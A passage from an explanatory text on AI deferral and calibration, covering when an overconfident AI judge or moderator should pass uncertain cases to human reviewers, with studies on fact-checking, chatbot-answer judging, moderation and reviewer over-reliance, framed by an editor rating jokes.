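In the fact-checking trial, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. In the second trial, the questions where the AI was unsure were mostly hard for everybody, so even a perfectly calibrated AI could gain little from asking people.

### From facts to taste

The formula for the improvement also applies to jokes, but human accuracy means something different there. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. This is true of Maria's answer about herself and the whole pool's answer about the pool, but not of one random subscriber's answer about the others.

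So the 8.9% in the second trial is weak evidence of how often people could correct an AI on matters of taste. Maria can correct every error on a question about herself, but when the question is about a random subscriber, asking a different subscriber can even lower accuracy, as with the 60/40 joke.

The editor still has to measure how well people do on the deferred items themselves, because their average over all items can mislead in either direction. It did in the fact-checking trial, where people were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it deferred.

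Showing evidence only partly helps with subjective judgements. Background information can help a subscriber understand a joke, but it doesn't settle whether she should find it funny.

### Confident judges of chatbot answers

In one practical case, no threshold helped. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. It is far cheaper than a large language model, so they used it as the first judge and escalated its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. No humans took part in the decisions.

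In one test, judges read 200 general chatbot responses without any reference material and said whether each contained made-up facts. Half of the responses did, according to existing human labels.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

JEV's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. At the prices in the joke example, accepting 1,000 such verdicts would cost 465 and deferring them all would cost 200. Deferring only the verdicts below a confidence threshold would do no better than deferring the same number at random.

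This tests factual accuracy in prose, so it doesn't show how well the judges recognise good writing. Errors in the labels could also explain some of the poor agreement. The researchers didn't recheck these 200, but they did recheck disputed labels for a sample of short answers from the same dataset. Correcting those labels reduced JEV's errors on 240 answers from 30 to 10. Incorrect labels make a judge look overconfident, and an editor who tuned a threshold to them would defer too much.

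JEV's confidence was much more useful on comparisons of chatbot answers, which are closer to a judgement of taste. It had an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning. Li and colleagues also fixed a threshold of 0.9 in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs, most of them from RewardBench. JEV escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of its errors. The combined system was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

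Elaborate writing led JEV to make confident errors. RM-Bench, another set of pairs, presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was. A rule that accepts every judgement with confidence of at least 0.9 would therefore accept about five times as many errors per accepted pair when the worse answer is more elaborate.

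RM-Bench counts a preference for the elaborate answer as an error because that answer has worse content. In matters of taste, this preference might not be an error, since some readers prefer the fuller version. The editor could find out whether subscribers do by having them compare jokes that differ mainly in length or polish, then checking the AI's confidence on those pairs separately.

Even simple overconfidence can need a different correction for each task. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV on small labelled samples and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for a set of difficult reasoning and coding pairs, and 4.45 for the short factual answers. So JEV seemed underconfident on the first and overconfident on the other two. On new items, the correction improved log loss from 0.496 to 0.304 for the factual answers but slightly worsened it for both sets of pairs. The samples were probably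 too small to give reliable temperatures.

A threshold chosen on a mixture of tasks can also do badly on some of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7 chosen this way raised the score on RewardBench by 0.8 points over that judge alone but lowered it by 4.8 points on the difficult pairs. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs used to choose the threshold were difficult. An editor who tunes a threshold mostly on puns therefore shouldn't rely on it for satire.

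### Content moderation

Content moderation is closer to a judgement of taste than fact-checking is, because moderators often disagree about whether a post is hateful or breaks a rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) examined JEV's decisions for six online communities and reports that JEV was right on 69.5% of the cases it judged. JEV had a confidence of at least 0.8 on 48.7% of the cases and was right on 84.5% of those. Its accuracy on the rest must have been about 55%, so sending people the cases below 0.8 would give them the ones on which JEV did little better than chance.

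Laya's confidence was a less useful warning, although the model is open and has a similar design, because it often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same threshold can therefore work for one model and fail for another on the same task, so the editor has to retest it whenever she changes the model.

Bachar and colleagues tried to improve how posts are ranked by risk of error. They combined several signals from an LLM, including its token probabilities, the gap between its two most likely labels and its stated confidence. A small regression, fitted to labelled posts, estimated how strongly each signal predicted an error. Unlike moving a threshold, this can change which posts rank as riskiest. They report that it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures for models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families.

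They also found that asking the LLMs to reason step by step before deciding inflated confidence and made calibration worse. They left the signals from this reasoning out of their reported results. The finding fits the earlier one that AI judges' scores become less spread out when the judges give an explanation first. A prompt meant to improve a judge's decisions can therefore leave fewer cases for people to check.

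The regression learns to predict whether the LLM's label matches the recorded label. If the recorded label reflects only the majority's decision, the system can still accept the LLM's labels for contested posts with high confidence.

The effect of overconfidence also depends on the price of a review. Bachar and colleagues estimate it at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. At that price, accepting all 1,000 jokes would still cost the editor 300, but deferring them all would cost 640. Even if the AI ranked the jokes correctly, deferring the less confident half would cost 395, with 75 for errors and 320 for reviews. She should therefore accept every joke, as the overconfident AI already does.

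### When reviewers see the AI's answer

A good deferral rule can still fail if the reviewer copies the AI's answer. In the fact-checking trial, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but 39.5% of the deferred ones. Reviewers who always followed its answer would have repeated those errors, so deferral would not have improved accuracy.

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments to find out what to show reviewers. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the deferred sentences, individual accuracy was 69.3% without help and 73.3% with only the search results and quotations. No other form of help gave a significant improvement.

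Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning along with the evidence helped people a great deal when the AI was right, raising their accuracy to about 85%. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing them the AI's confidence didn't prevent this, although they could see that it was low. With only the search results and quotations, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't fall when it was wrong.

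Another group saw two arguments from the AI, one for each verdict. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help people even when the AI was right. They may have ignored the AI's arguments.

These effects changed as the workers gained experience. In a later round, individual workers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the deferred sentences, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. A test with new reviewers may therefore overstate how much help experienced reviewers need.

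Xu and colleagues found less harm from showing people the AI's suggestions. For the questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. People were mostly adopting correct suggestions and did not get much better at catching the AI's mistakes.

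In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of seeing the AI's answer from the effect of knowing that it had deferred. They asked 198 people whether photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs on which an AI had deferred, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's answer was right on exactly half.

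People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the AI's answer lowered average accuracy across conditions from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy was lowest when the AI was wrong and people saw its answer but not that it had deferred. They were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance.

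Seeing only the AI's answer, rather than no message, raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing the answer would help only if the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs. That is unlikely, because a deferral rule picks out the photographs on which the AI is least reliable. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

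The effect of these messages on judgements of taste is even less clear. Concentrating harder can help somebody spot a distant gazelle, but it won't make her reaction to a joke more accurate. A subscriber who learns that the AI was unsure about a joke might look for flaws in it and find it less funny than she would have in her newsletter.

Showing the AI's answer is riskier, because it can change the reaction the editor wants to measure. In the photograph experiment, the share of people who agreed with the AI rose by 8 percentage points on average when they saw its answer. The rise was 11.6 points for judgements people were unsure about and 4.5 points for those they were confident about. If seeing the AI's "funny" shifted subscribers by 8 points on the 60/40 joke, the editor would record 68/32.

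The AI would then seem to agree with subscribers more often than it does. If the editor used those ratings to set a new threshold, the AI would decide more jokes by itself, and she would have fewer chances to notice the mistake. Bondi and colleagues could detect the effect on accuracy because they had reliable labels for the photographs. Jokes have no such labels, so the editor can only compare against ratings from people who haven't seen the AI's answer. She should therefore collect subscribers' reactions before showing them any prediction. If she has to show one, she can hide it from a random group of subscribers and measure how much it changes the others' ratings.
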